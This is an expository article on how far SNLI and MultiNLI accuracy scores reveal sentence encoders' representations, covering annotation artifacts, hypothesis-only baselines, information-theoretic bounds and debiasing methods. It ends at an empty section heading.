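# What MultiNLI and SNLI accuracy can and cannot show about the internal representations of sentence encoders

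## The two datasets and the argument from accuracy to representation

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how the truth of one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. It contradicts the hypothesis if the two cannot both be true of the same situation, and it is neutral if it does neither. Computer scientists have tested language-processing programs on this task since at least the mid-2000s, at first mostly under the name "recognising textual entailment".

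Two large English datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2017), made natural language inference a standard test for neural networks. Researchers soon also used accuracy on them to evaluate sentence encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). They took high accuracy as evidence that the vector represented the sentence's meaning. But accuracy measures only how often a model's labels match the dataset's, so any conclusion about the vectors needs further argument.

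### How crowd workers wrote the pairs

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. Earlier hand-labelled collections were too small to train neural networks well. The textual entailment challenges supplied fewer than a thousand pairs each, and SICK, a partly machine-made dataset from 2014, had 4,500 for training.

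Nearly all of SNLI's premises are captions from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Bowman and colleagues showed a caption, without its photograph, to workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave an example of each for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

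| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

Captions also made it easier to decide whether two sentences refer to the same thing, an old difficulty in labeling contradictions. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences concern the same boat; otherwise the pair is neutral. When both sentences describe one photograph, a worker can safely assume that "the dog" is the same dog in both.

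About 2,500 workers contributed. Each wrote one hypothesis per label, so the labels are almost exactly balanced, and a program that always predicts the most common label is correct on 34.3% of the test set. Workers also knew the label before writing each hypothesis, and their writing habits left patterns that reveal it.

For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets, four more workers each chose a label. A label became official if it received at least three of the five votes. About 2% of these pairs had no majority label, and researchers leave them out, which is why *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) counts only 9,824 of the 10,000 SNLI test pairs as usable. All five votes were the same for only 58.3% of the pairs. Later researchers studied this disagreement using many more votes per pair.

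Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, found SNLI too narrow. Captions describe visible scenes, so words about time, belief ("know") or obligation ("should") hardly ever affect a label. The best models were also within a few points of human accuracy. Their Multi-Genre corpus, MultiNLI, keeps the SNLI procedure and changes the premises, which come from ten genres. Nine are sections of the Open American National Corpus, among them telephone calls, government documents, fundraising letters, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The tenth is fiction. The wording of the prompt varied a little with the genre, but the 387 workers again supplied one definitely correct sentence, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. Williams and colleagues give these figures for the two corpora:

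| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Development pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Test pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean length of premise, in words | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Single votes that match the majority label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Pairs with five identical votes | 58.3% | 58.2% |

Only five of the ten genres appear in MultiNLI's training set. The matched half of the test set draws its premises from those five, and the mismatched half from the other five. A model that has learned only the style of its training genres should therefore do worse on the mismatched half.

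### Encoders and sentence-pair models

*Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of model that researchers train on these pairs. One kind, the sentence encoder, processes the two sentences separately, turning the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v. A small classifier then uses the two vectors to pick a label. Researchers usually train the encoder and classifier together.

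The classifier's usual input is [u; v; |u−v|; u*v], four lists of numbers joined end to end. The third holds the absolute difference between u and v at each position, and the fourth holds the product. If u is (2, −1) and v is (1, 3), the classifier receives (2, −1, 1, 3, 1, 4, 2, −3). Swapping the premise and hypothesis leaves the difference and product unchanged, but entailment depends on their order. In an example from *Focus On Facts* (2026), "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up". The reverse does not hold, because the second sentence doesn't say what the person is wearing. The classifier can therefore get the direction of entailment only from u and v themselves.

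The recipe goes back to Mou, Men and colleagues (2015), who used the signed difference u−v in *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching*. They pointed out that this adds nothing to what the classifier can compute, since its next layer takes weighted sums of u and v and could form the difference itself. Adding it still raised their SNLI test accuracy from 79.3% to 81.6%, so part of a score reflects how easily training finds a good solution.

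A sentence-pair model takes in both sentences together. ESIM, the model in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), uses attention, which compares each word of one sentence with the words of the other and lines up those that correspond. Williams and colleagues measured 86.7% accuracy for ESIM on SNLI, against 81.5% for an encoder built from a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the words in both directions. On matched MultiNLI the figures were 72.3% and 66.9%. Fine-tuned sentence-pair models have since passed 90% on SNLI, according to *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025). BERT, a pretrained network from 2018, is also a sentence-pair model when fine-tuned on NLI, though researchers often call it an "encoder" in a looser sense. None of these sentence-pair models computes a vector for the premise that is independent of the hypothesis, so their scores cannot be evidence about how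 a model represents a sentence on its own.

The organisers of the RepEval 2017 shared task, a public competition on MultiNLI, wrote their rules with this difference in mind. Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) report in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* that every entry had to represent each sentence as one fixed-length vector. The organisers excluded attention between the two sentences and models that store a sentence as a variable-length sequence of vectors, because models with these devices differ much more in how they align the two sentences than in how they represent each one, so a contest open to them would have ranked methods of alignment. Five teams entered. The best single model, by Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal, reached 74.5% on the matched test and 73.5% on the mismatched one, against 67.0% and 67.6% for a BiLSTM baseline.

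### From scores to vectors to grammar

The rules make sense only if a score for a pair of vectors is informative about the vectors. The argument that it is has three steps:

1. A model that labels the pairs accurately is skilled at inference.
2. A model with that skill must have the meanings of the sentences in its vectors.
3. Vectors with those contents show how the encoder is structured, for instance that it combines words according to the grammar of the sentence.

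Few researchers state the argument this explicitly, but the founding papers rely on parts of it. Bowman and colleagues called NLI "an ideal testing ground for theories of semantic representation". Williams and colleagues held that the only hard thing a system must do to succeed at NLI is represent sentence meaning thoroughly, including tense, quantifiers such as "all" and "few", and what pronouns refer to. Nangia and colleagues saw that scores held up on unfamiliar genres and concluded that the entries had learned "reasonably domain-independent representations for sentence meaning". Mou and colleagues extended the argument to grammar. Their encoder, which combined words along a parse tree (a diagram of which word governs which), scored 79.3%, compared with 77.0% for an ordinary convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words. They took this and similar comparisons as verifying the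 rationale for building an encoder around the tree.

An older claim gave the argument some authority. In 2008 Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning called mastery of open-domain inference "a necessary (if not sufficient) condition" for understanding language, and *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* repeats the line. If they are right, a program that cannot draw inferences does not understand language. But their claim doesn't support the argument from accuracy, which starts from success, because a necessary condition may not be sufficient, as they acknowledge in the parenthesis.

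The same early papers also contain results that weaken each step, starting with the one about skill at inference. Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words in order, on SNLI. It scored 77.6% on SNLI but, with no further training, 46.7% on SICK, which has the same three labels. They suspected that small differences in how the two projects had explained the task to workers caused the drop. Williams and colleagues trained a BiLSTM on MultiNLI that scored 50.8% on SNLI, compared with 81.5% for one trained on SNLI.

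However, models scored about the same on MultiNLI's matched and mismatched halves, with the BiLSTM scoring 66.9% on both. This is evidence that the models had learned more than the vocabulary of the five training genres. But the mismatched half differs only in where its premises come from. The same group of workers wrote the hypotheses for both halves, in response to the same three requests, so a model that exploited their writing habits would do equally well on both.

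Accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a model computed sentence vectors at all. Alongside their LSTM, Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier that used hand-chosen features instead of sentence vectors. These features were the words and two-word sequences of the hypothesis, the amount of overlap with the premise, and pairs of words or two-word sequences drawn one from each sentence. The classifier scored 78.2%, slightly above the LSTM. When they trained it on just a hundred pairs, its strongest features included the rule that "playing" in the premise goes with "outside" in the hypothesis, which is usually right because most captions describe outdoor scenes. An encoder that added up the vectors of a sentence's words scored 75.3%. All the models they examined judged that a caption about a German shepherd biting a man entails "A man bit a dog." Unlike a sum of word vectors, an LSTM can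 in principle represent who bit whom, but a lead of 2.3 points over the summing encoder is not enough to show that this LSTM did.

Mou and colleagues' own figures further weaken the inference to grammar. Their tree-based encoder scored 2.3 points higher than the ordinary convolutional network. Giving the classifier the difference and product of the two sentence vectors, as well as the vectors themselves, then raised accuracy by 2.8 points, to 82.1%. A change outside the encoder therefore raised accuracy more than the tree did, yet they based a conclusion about sentence structure on the tree's gain. Qian Chen's team at RepEval likewise gained over three points from difference and product features.

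Nangia and colleagues also asked teams for the vectors of specially constructed sentences, which varied in who did what and in whether they contained a negation, and measured which vectors lay close together. The systems for which teams supplied vectors behaved much alike, with no clear correlation between this behaviour and accuracy on MultiNLI. Closeness is a crude measure and can miss information that a classifier would find. Still, accuracy differences of several points had no visible counterpart in the vectors, where the argument from accuracy to representation implies there should be one.

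They also took a thousand sentences from the matched test set and found the nearest other sentence to each. Depending on the system, the neighbour came from the same genre in 54.7% to 74.0% of cases. No label requires a record of genre, so the vectors seem to have contained something that the score could not reveal. (Some of the effect may be a matter of topic, since the nearest sentence was often the premise or a hypothesis from the same set.)

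### What a score does imply

An accuracy score still implies something about the vectors, and information theory can quantify it. The argument assumes only that the classifier has no access to the sentences except through u and v.

Uncertainty is measurable in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Three equally likely labels carry log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Suppose now that a model labels 85% of pairs correctly, so that its error rate ε is 0.15. Someone who knows the model's prediction is still a little uncertain about the true label, and Fano's inequality sets a ceiling on how much. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it as two questions. Is the prediction right? That question carries at most

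h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1−ε) log₂ (1−ε) = 0.610 bits.

If the prediction is wrong, which of the other labels is correct? With two left, the answer is worth at most one bit, and the question arises for 15% of pairs, which adds 0.150. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 0.760 bits, and the prediction carries at least

1.585 − 0.760 = 0.825 bits

of information about the label. The vectors must carry at least as much, because of a second theorem, the data processing inequality: no computation on u and v can yield more information about the label than u and v already contain. For the 74.5% of the best single RepEval model, the same sum gives 0.51 bits. For one right answer in three, the rate of blind guessing, it gives zero.

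Sampling error moves the bound by only about 0.025 bits, because an accuracy of 85% on SNLI's 9,824 usable test pairs has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

This part of the inference from accuracy to representation is sound, and neuroscientists reason the same way. They train a classifier to tell from a brain scan what a person was looking at, and above-chance accuracy indicates that the scanned region carries information about what the person saw. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, describe this practice and warn that Fano's bound may be far below the true mutual information. The two are equal only if the error rate is the same whichever label the model predicts and the mistakes are spread evenly over the remaining labels (*Attention Deficits in Language Models*, 2026).

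The bound is also small compared with what a representation of meaning would need. Even a perfect score guarantees only 1.585 bits per pair, whereas picking out one of SNLI's 37,026 distinct words, if all were equally likely, takes about 15 bits. Those 1.585 bits are about the label, which describes a relation between two sentences. The bound therefore applies to u and v together, and it allows most of the information to be in v alone. For a sentence-pair model, the same calculation applies to the internal state that its last layer uses, which already mixes the two sentences.

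Low scores support even weaker conclusions. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, distinguish the total information in a vector from the part that a given type of classifier can use. A label may be fully recoverable from a vector, but not by a classifier that only takes weighted sums. This distinction applies to *Focus On Facts*, which describes an encoder trained to give two texts similar vectors when they state exactly the same facts. Simple classifiers on [u; v; |u−v|] reached 71% on SNLI before that training and 53% after it. Fano's lower bound on the information the vectors carry about the label therefore drops from 0.43 to 0.12 bits. The actual amount could be unchanged, so the experiment cannot show whether the training removed the information or moved it to where those classifiers could not use it.

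### One set of answers, many representations

Fano's inequality concerns only the amount of information in a vector, so it doesn't show the form in which the vector carries its 0.825 bits. Inferring a vector's structure from its contents requires knowing that form, and there is a mathematical obstacle to this inference.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse the simplest network that has an internal representation. It multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the representation, then multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network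 still solved its task of placing the items in a hierarchy.

The same transformation works on the kind of encoder Bowman and colleagues tested, where the classifier receives only u and v. If we multiply every sentence vector by Q and build Q⁻¹ into the classifier's first layer, each of the 9,824 test pairs gets the same label as before. But the distances between sentences can change greatly, so two sentences that were close neighbours may no longer be.

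Training may favor some of these solutions over others, and Braun and colleagues' results partly support this. If the network must also keep its weights as small as possible, the pattern of similarities among its representations becomes unique and reflects the task. Requiring robustness to small random changes in the weights has a comparable effect, but requiring a low error rate on new data or robustness to input noise does not. The proofs cover two-layer linear networks, and simulations extend the findings to nonlinear ones, so the results do not establish how much a trained BiLSTM's representations can vary. They do show that properties of the weights determine the representation, and test accuracy does not measure those properties.

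Multiplying by Q rearranges information without destroying any, but encoders with equal scores can also differ in what information they keep. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations with the same information about the input serve equally well for every task that the input determines. They also prove that two representations can serve one task equally well while discarding different details that the task does not need. For example, one encoder might record the tense of the verb while another drops it. The two could earn the same score on SNLI, where temporal reasoning is too rare to affect performance, according to Williams and colleagues.

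## Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier that researchers train and test without the premises. Without a premise, the classifier can't judge whether the hypothesis follows from it or contradicts it, so it should do no better than always predicting the most common label. In 2018, two groups showed that such classifiers do much better than that on SNLI and MultiNLI.

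Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as a bag of words and two-word sequences. These are its accuracies in per cent:

| | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

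Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 67% means that SNLI's hypotheses alone carry at least 0.34 bits of information about the label.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of encoder as Conneau and colleagues but gave the classifier only v, the hypothesis vector. The classifier scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on each half of MultiNLI's development set.

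This raises the baseline for judging an encoder's score. Bowman and colleagues' LSTM scored 77.6%, which is 43 points above always guessing the most common label but only about 9 above a classifier that doesn't see the premise. The premise vector u has to account only for accuracy beyond what the hypothesis vector v can supply alone. Better classifiers have raised that hypothesis-only accuracy, with BERT reaching 72% on SNLI.

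### What gives the label away

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word with each label in the training set:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. For an unrelated word, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is zero. In a similar count, Poliak and colleagues found "sleeping" 108 times in SNLI hypotheses, 88% of them in contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of the pairs, so the fraction is 0.88/0.33, or about 2.6. A word that occurs only once would get a fraction of 3 for whichever label it happened to occur with. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, which brings the fraction for such a word to almost 1.

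The words with the highest PMI suggest how workers went about the job. Their habits also resemble the example about two dogs in a field that SNLI's instructions contained:

| Label | Typical words | Probable habit | Phrase in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | replace a detail with something more general | "animals outdoors" |
| neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | add a plausible detail, cause or purpose | "to catch a stick" |
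| contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | deny the scene or describe an incompatible one | "sitting on a couch" |

Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. The resemblance is suggestive, but they did not test this by giving other workers a different example. Some cues have more to do with the photographs. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is probably frequent in contradictions because so many captions describe dogs.

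Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer, and half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral. Workers seem to have produced many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

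No single cue explains the 67%. Of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI, even the most frequent occurs in only 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier must be combining many weak cues, some of them longer than a word. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a search for phrases of up to three words, possibly with gaps between them. Hypotheses that begin with "A", continue with any two words and end in "outdoors" are entailments 95.9% of the time, and those containing "video games" are contradictions 85.2% of the time. A classifier that used only such phrases scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one that used only single words.

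### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues ran their classifier on ten datasets to see whether the cues depend on how a dataset is made. For SNLI and MultiNLI, workers wrote hypotheses to fit given labels. For five others, including SICK, people only judged existing pairs. The remaining three were converted automatically from datasets for other tasks.

The hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten test sets. Its lead was 35 points on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI. On the test sets where people only judged sentence pairs and didn't write them, its lead was at most 6.5 points, and on three of those it was zero. The cues therefore seem to come mainly from asking people to write hypotheses that fit a given label.

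There were exceptions, however. On SPR, one of the converted datasets, the lead was 21 points, and the classifier outscored the best published system that saw the premises. SPR's hypotheses state properties of things in an event, and anyone can judge one such as "Experts were sentient" without a premise. On FN+, where a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, the cue was bad grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. A high hypothesis-only score can thus reflect knowledge of the world or ungrammatical sentences as well as workers' habits, and the only way to tell which is to inspect the items.

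A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot detect those that involve both sentences. The classifier gained nothing on SICK, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap between the two sentences predicted SICK's labels well. The later test set HANS targets shortcuts that involve both sentences.

### Easy and hard items

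A cue in the data is not necessarily one that a model with access to both sentences uses. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called an item "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis, and "hard" otherwise. Then they trained three sentence-pair models in the ordinary way and scored them on each part:

| Model | SNLI, all | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | Easy | Hard |
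|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Easy items make up 67% of SNLI's test set, so for DAM, the decomposable attention model, overall accuracy should be

0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 61.9 + 22.9 = 84.8,

and the measured figure is 84.7. Sentence encoders have the same weakness. For the encoder of Conneau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues measured 84.5% on the whole test set and 69.3% on the hard items.

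Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts" and pointed out that most of their success comes from easy items. The 23-point gap between DAM's accuracy on easy and hard items is stronger evidence of this reliance than the share of its correct answers that come from easy items. Easy items account for 61.9 of DAM's 84.8 points, or 73% of its correct answers, but they make up 67% of the test, so a model equally accurate on both parts would still get 67% of its correct answers from them.

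Reliance on cues is one explanation of the gap, and the way hard items were selected is another. Hard items are the ones that fastText got wrong, and some may be difficult for any model, for instance because the sentences are odd. Even a model that weighed all the evidence correctly would do worse on them, because when the premise leaves some doubt, the best guess on SNLI is the label that the hypothesis favours, and that guess is usually wrong on hard items.

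Success on an easy item is just as ambiguous. A model could correctly label "A man is sleeping" as contradicting a caption about a man surfing either by comparing the two activities or by detecting the word "sleeping", and its score would be the same. Gururangan and colleagues note that "artifacts do not render any particular example incorrect"; the problem is that too many of SNLI's contradictions are like this one.

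Accuracy on the hard items also limits how much a model could be relying on cues. A copy of fastText would score zero on them, and random guessing would score about 33%. DAM scored 69.4%, which is difficult to explain unless it used the premise.

Pretrained models do better still. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 91.7% on SNLI as a whole and 82.7% on the hard items. They also built a stricter hard set of items where every phrase that strongly predicts a label predicts the wrong one. One hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." "No" usually signals contradiction and "his way" usually signals neutral, but the correct label is entailment. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on the 327 SNLI items of this kind, against 98.9% on items where all such phrases predict the right label. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal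 on how researchers define the hard items.

### Changing the premise

A more direct test changes the premise and keeps the hypothesis, with all its cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote 300 SNLI premises by hand so that a different label became correct. They chose items that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl from a green field to the middle of the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

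A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answers and get nearly all of the new pairs wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, got 73% of them right, compared with 91% on the normal test set. Its accuracy was 90% on pairs changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% on pairs changed from neutral to entailment. The low figure is consistent with the model still being influenced by the added details typical of neutral hypotheses, although it is a rough estimate because there were only 50 pairs for each type of change. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only baseline warns that models might be ignoring the premise but does not prove that they are.

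Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reached a less reassuring result on MultiNLI, where they also found that a hypothesis-only model could score as much as 61.7%. They replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The two sentences then have nothing to do with each other, and the right label is neutral, as it was for all 50 new pairs they checked by hand. (They left SNLI out because the check failed there: its annotators assume that both sentences describe one photograph, which turns many random pairs into contradictions.)

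Twelve fine-tuned models were each tested only on pairs that the model had first labelled as entailment or contradiction. When the premise was made irrelevant, the models changed their answer in 46.9% to 81.8% of cases, depending on the model. In the other cases, they kept their original label.

MultiNLI's training set contains hardly any unrelated pairs, since workers wrote each hypothesis for its premise, so the models had little chance to learn how to handle them. When Elazar and colleagues added such pairs to the training data, the rate at which a change of premise affected T5-large's answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 89.3% before and after. Two models with identical accuracy can thus differ by 28 points in this rate. Even the higher rate does not guarantee that the model is making inferences, because a model that only measured word overlap would also detect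 that a random premise does not fit.

### Which correlations count as artefacts

The word "cat" clearly should not signal contradiction, but it is less clear whether "not" should. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a general rule in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. They argue that all complex language-understanding tasks are competency problems, because context can reverse what any word contributes, and that every correlation between a single word and a label is therefore spurious. For example, a film review that contains "amazing" is probably favourable, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

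They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Imagine that a worker draws examples from an unbiased source with two equally common labels. When a certain word appears with the wrong label for the worker's taste, the worker discards the example with probability r and draws again. For every example with the word and the favoured label, 1 − r examples with the word and the other label survive. The favoured label's share is therefore

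1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not change the share and only makes the bias easier to detect.

This leads to a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and a fraction p of those occurrences are in pairs with a given label, then for three equally common labels

z = (p − 1/3) / √( (1/3)(2/3) / n ).

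Take a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them in neutral pairs. Its PMI is close to zero, but z is 5.7, beyond the threshold of about 5 that allows for testing SNLI's 28,000 different words at once. The test picks up common words with a slight leaning, which a ranking by PMI misses. The two strongest for neutral are "for" and "to", and the strongest for entailment is "there". ("To catch a stick" and "There are animals outdoors" illustrate those same labels in the workers' instructions.)

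Slight associations between words and labels also affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave an ALBERT model trained on SNLI single words as its only input. The model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers concede, so the effect within a real sentence could differ.

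Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlations between words and labels arise even when nobody is biased. In a toy grammar of restaurant reviews, words are uncorrelated with the verdict only if negated and plain statements are equally common under both verdicts, which is almost never true of real text. Eisenstein suggests considering whether the label would change if the word did. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the verdict, so a correlation between "pizza" and praise is spurious. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the verdict. Deciding which words are like "pizza" takes knowledge of the task, which word counts can't supply. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws the same distinction and argues that features the label does depend on are more common in language tasks.

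By that criterion, few of SNLI's cues would be purely spurious. If the premise describes a dog, changing "cat" to "dog" in the hypothesis can turn a contradiction into an entailment. But whether "cat" counts as spurious matters little for conclusions about encoders. A word that predicts the label without the premise raises the score of a model that has represented nothing of the premise, even if the label also depends on that word.

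### Removing the cues

Deleting items that contain cues to the label is a difficult way to remove the bias. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of neutral or entailment. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend the argument with four short reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and will then misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would still leave longer combinations that predict the label, and balancing all combinations would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a perfect balance is desirable, since people rely on default assumptions whenever a text leaves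 something unsaid.

Partial filtering reduces the cues. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that an earlier project had selected as "ambiguous" for a model during training. Far fewer words in that subset leaned significantly toward one label than in a random sample of the same size.

The effect on models is more mixed. Liu and colleagues removed every training item with a phrase that predicts some label more than 80% of the time, which left 67% of SNLI. ESIM trained on this data scored 70.9% on their strict hard set, compared with 67.9% after training on a random subset of the same size, but its overall accuracy was 86.2% rather than 86.9%. A threshold of 50% left 4% of the data. The gap between easy and hard items then shrank from 45 points to 9 for the encoder of Conneau and colleagues, mostly because accuracy on easy items fell from 93.8% to 64.6%.

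*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) keeps all the items but weights each by 1/P(label | hypothesis). Suppose a hypothesis with "nobody" belongs to a contradiction with probability 0.9 and to each of the other labels with probability 0.05. The contradictions get a weight of 1.11 and the others get 20. Since 0.9 × 1.11 and 0.05 × 20 both equal 1, the hypothesis no longer predicts the label after weighting. In practice, a small constant keeps the weights from becoming enormous.

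With a suitable constant, a hypothesis-only model trained on the reweighted SNLI was close to guessing. Its AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 to 0.53. The results for DIIN, which sees both sentences, were as follows:

| Accuracy of DIIN, in per cent | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, all | 87.0 | 78.9 |
| SNLI, easy | 93.5 | 80.7 |
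| SNLI, hard | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| SICK | 52.1 | 52.7 |
| JOCI | 45.6 | 46.2 |

The cues may have contributed less than the eight points lost on SNLI, because very uneven weights also make training less efficient. The gains elsewhere are small. When Zhang and colleagues reweighted MultiNLI instead, accuracy on its hard items fell from 66.2% to 62.2%, although accuracy on JOCI, a dataset of common-sense inferences, rose from 41.2% to 48.6%. The more recent method in Mathew's *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it reduced agreement with a hypothesis-only model by only five points.

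Zhang and colleagues also found that the cues carry over between the corpora. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI had an AUC of 0.63 on matched MultiNLI, and one trained on MultiNLI had an AUC of 0.65 on SNLI. When a model trained on one corpus does well on the other, part of its success may therefore come from habits that both groups of workers shared.

### Hypotheses that language models wrote

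Researchers now often use language models in place of crowd workers, which might remove the workers' habits from the data. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models SNLI's instructions and had them write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on each set and checked 300 labels per set by hand. The accuracies below come from an earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*.

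| Writer of the hypotheses | Single-word classifier | BERT | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were at least as good as the crowd workers', but a classifier could predict almost all of them from the hypotheses alone. The models repeated phrases far more than people do. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 wrote, typically in hypotheses labeled as contradictions. Ten well-chosen words were enough for over 60% accuracy on each of the model-written sets, whereas on SNLI ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label.

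GPT-4's hypotheses share some patterns with those written by SNLI's crowd workers. A BERT classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself. Several of the words that gave away the label came straight from the instructions, including "There" for entailment and "catch" for neutral. This lends some support to the idea that the example in those instructions had also primed the crowd workers, though language models are known to copy from their prompts and people may do so less.

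Some newer datasets come with their own hypothesis-only check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models had F1 scores between 21 and 29 when they saw only the hypothesis, and between 76 and 88 when they also saw the premise. Random guessing would score 33, and the paper takes the lower hypothesis-only scores as evidence that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But the models appear to have answered from a prompt, without training on SEA-NLI's labels, so they had no chance to learn which words go with which label. A model that sees no premise may also answer "neutral" most of the time, and always answering "neutral" would score about 17 on an F1 averaged over three equally common labels. Training a classifier on the hypotheses, as the two groups did in 2018, would be a much stronger test.

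## A hundred new labels per sentence pair

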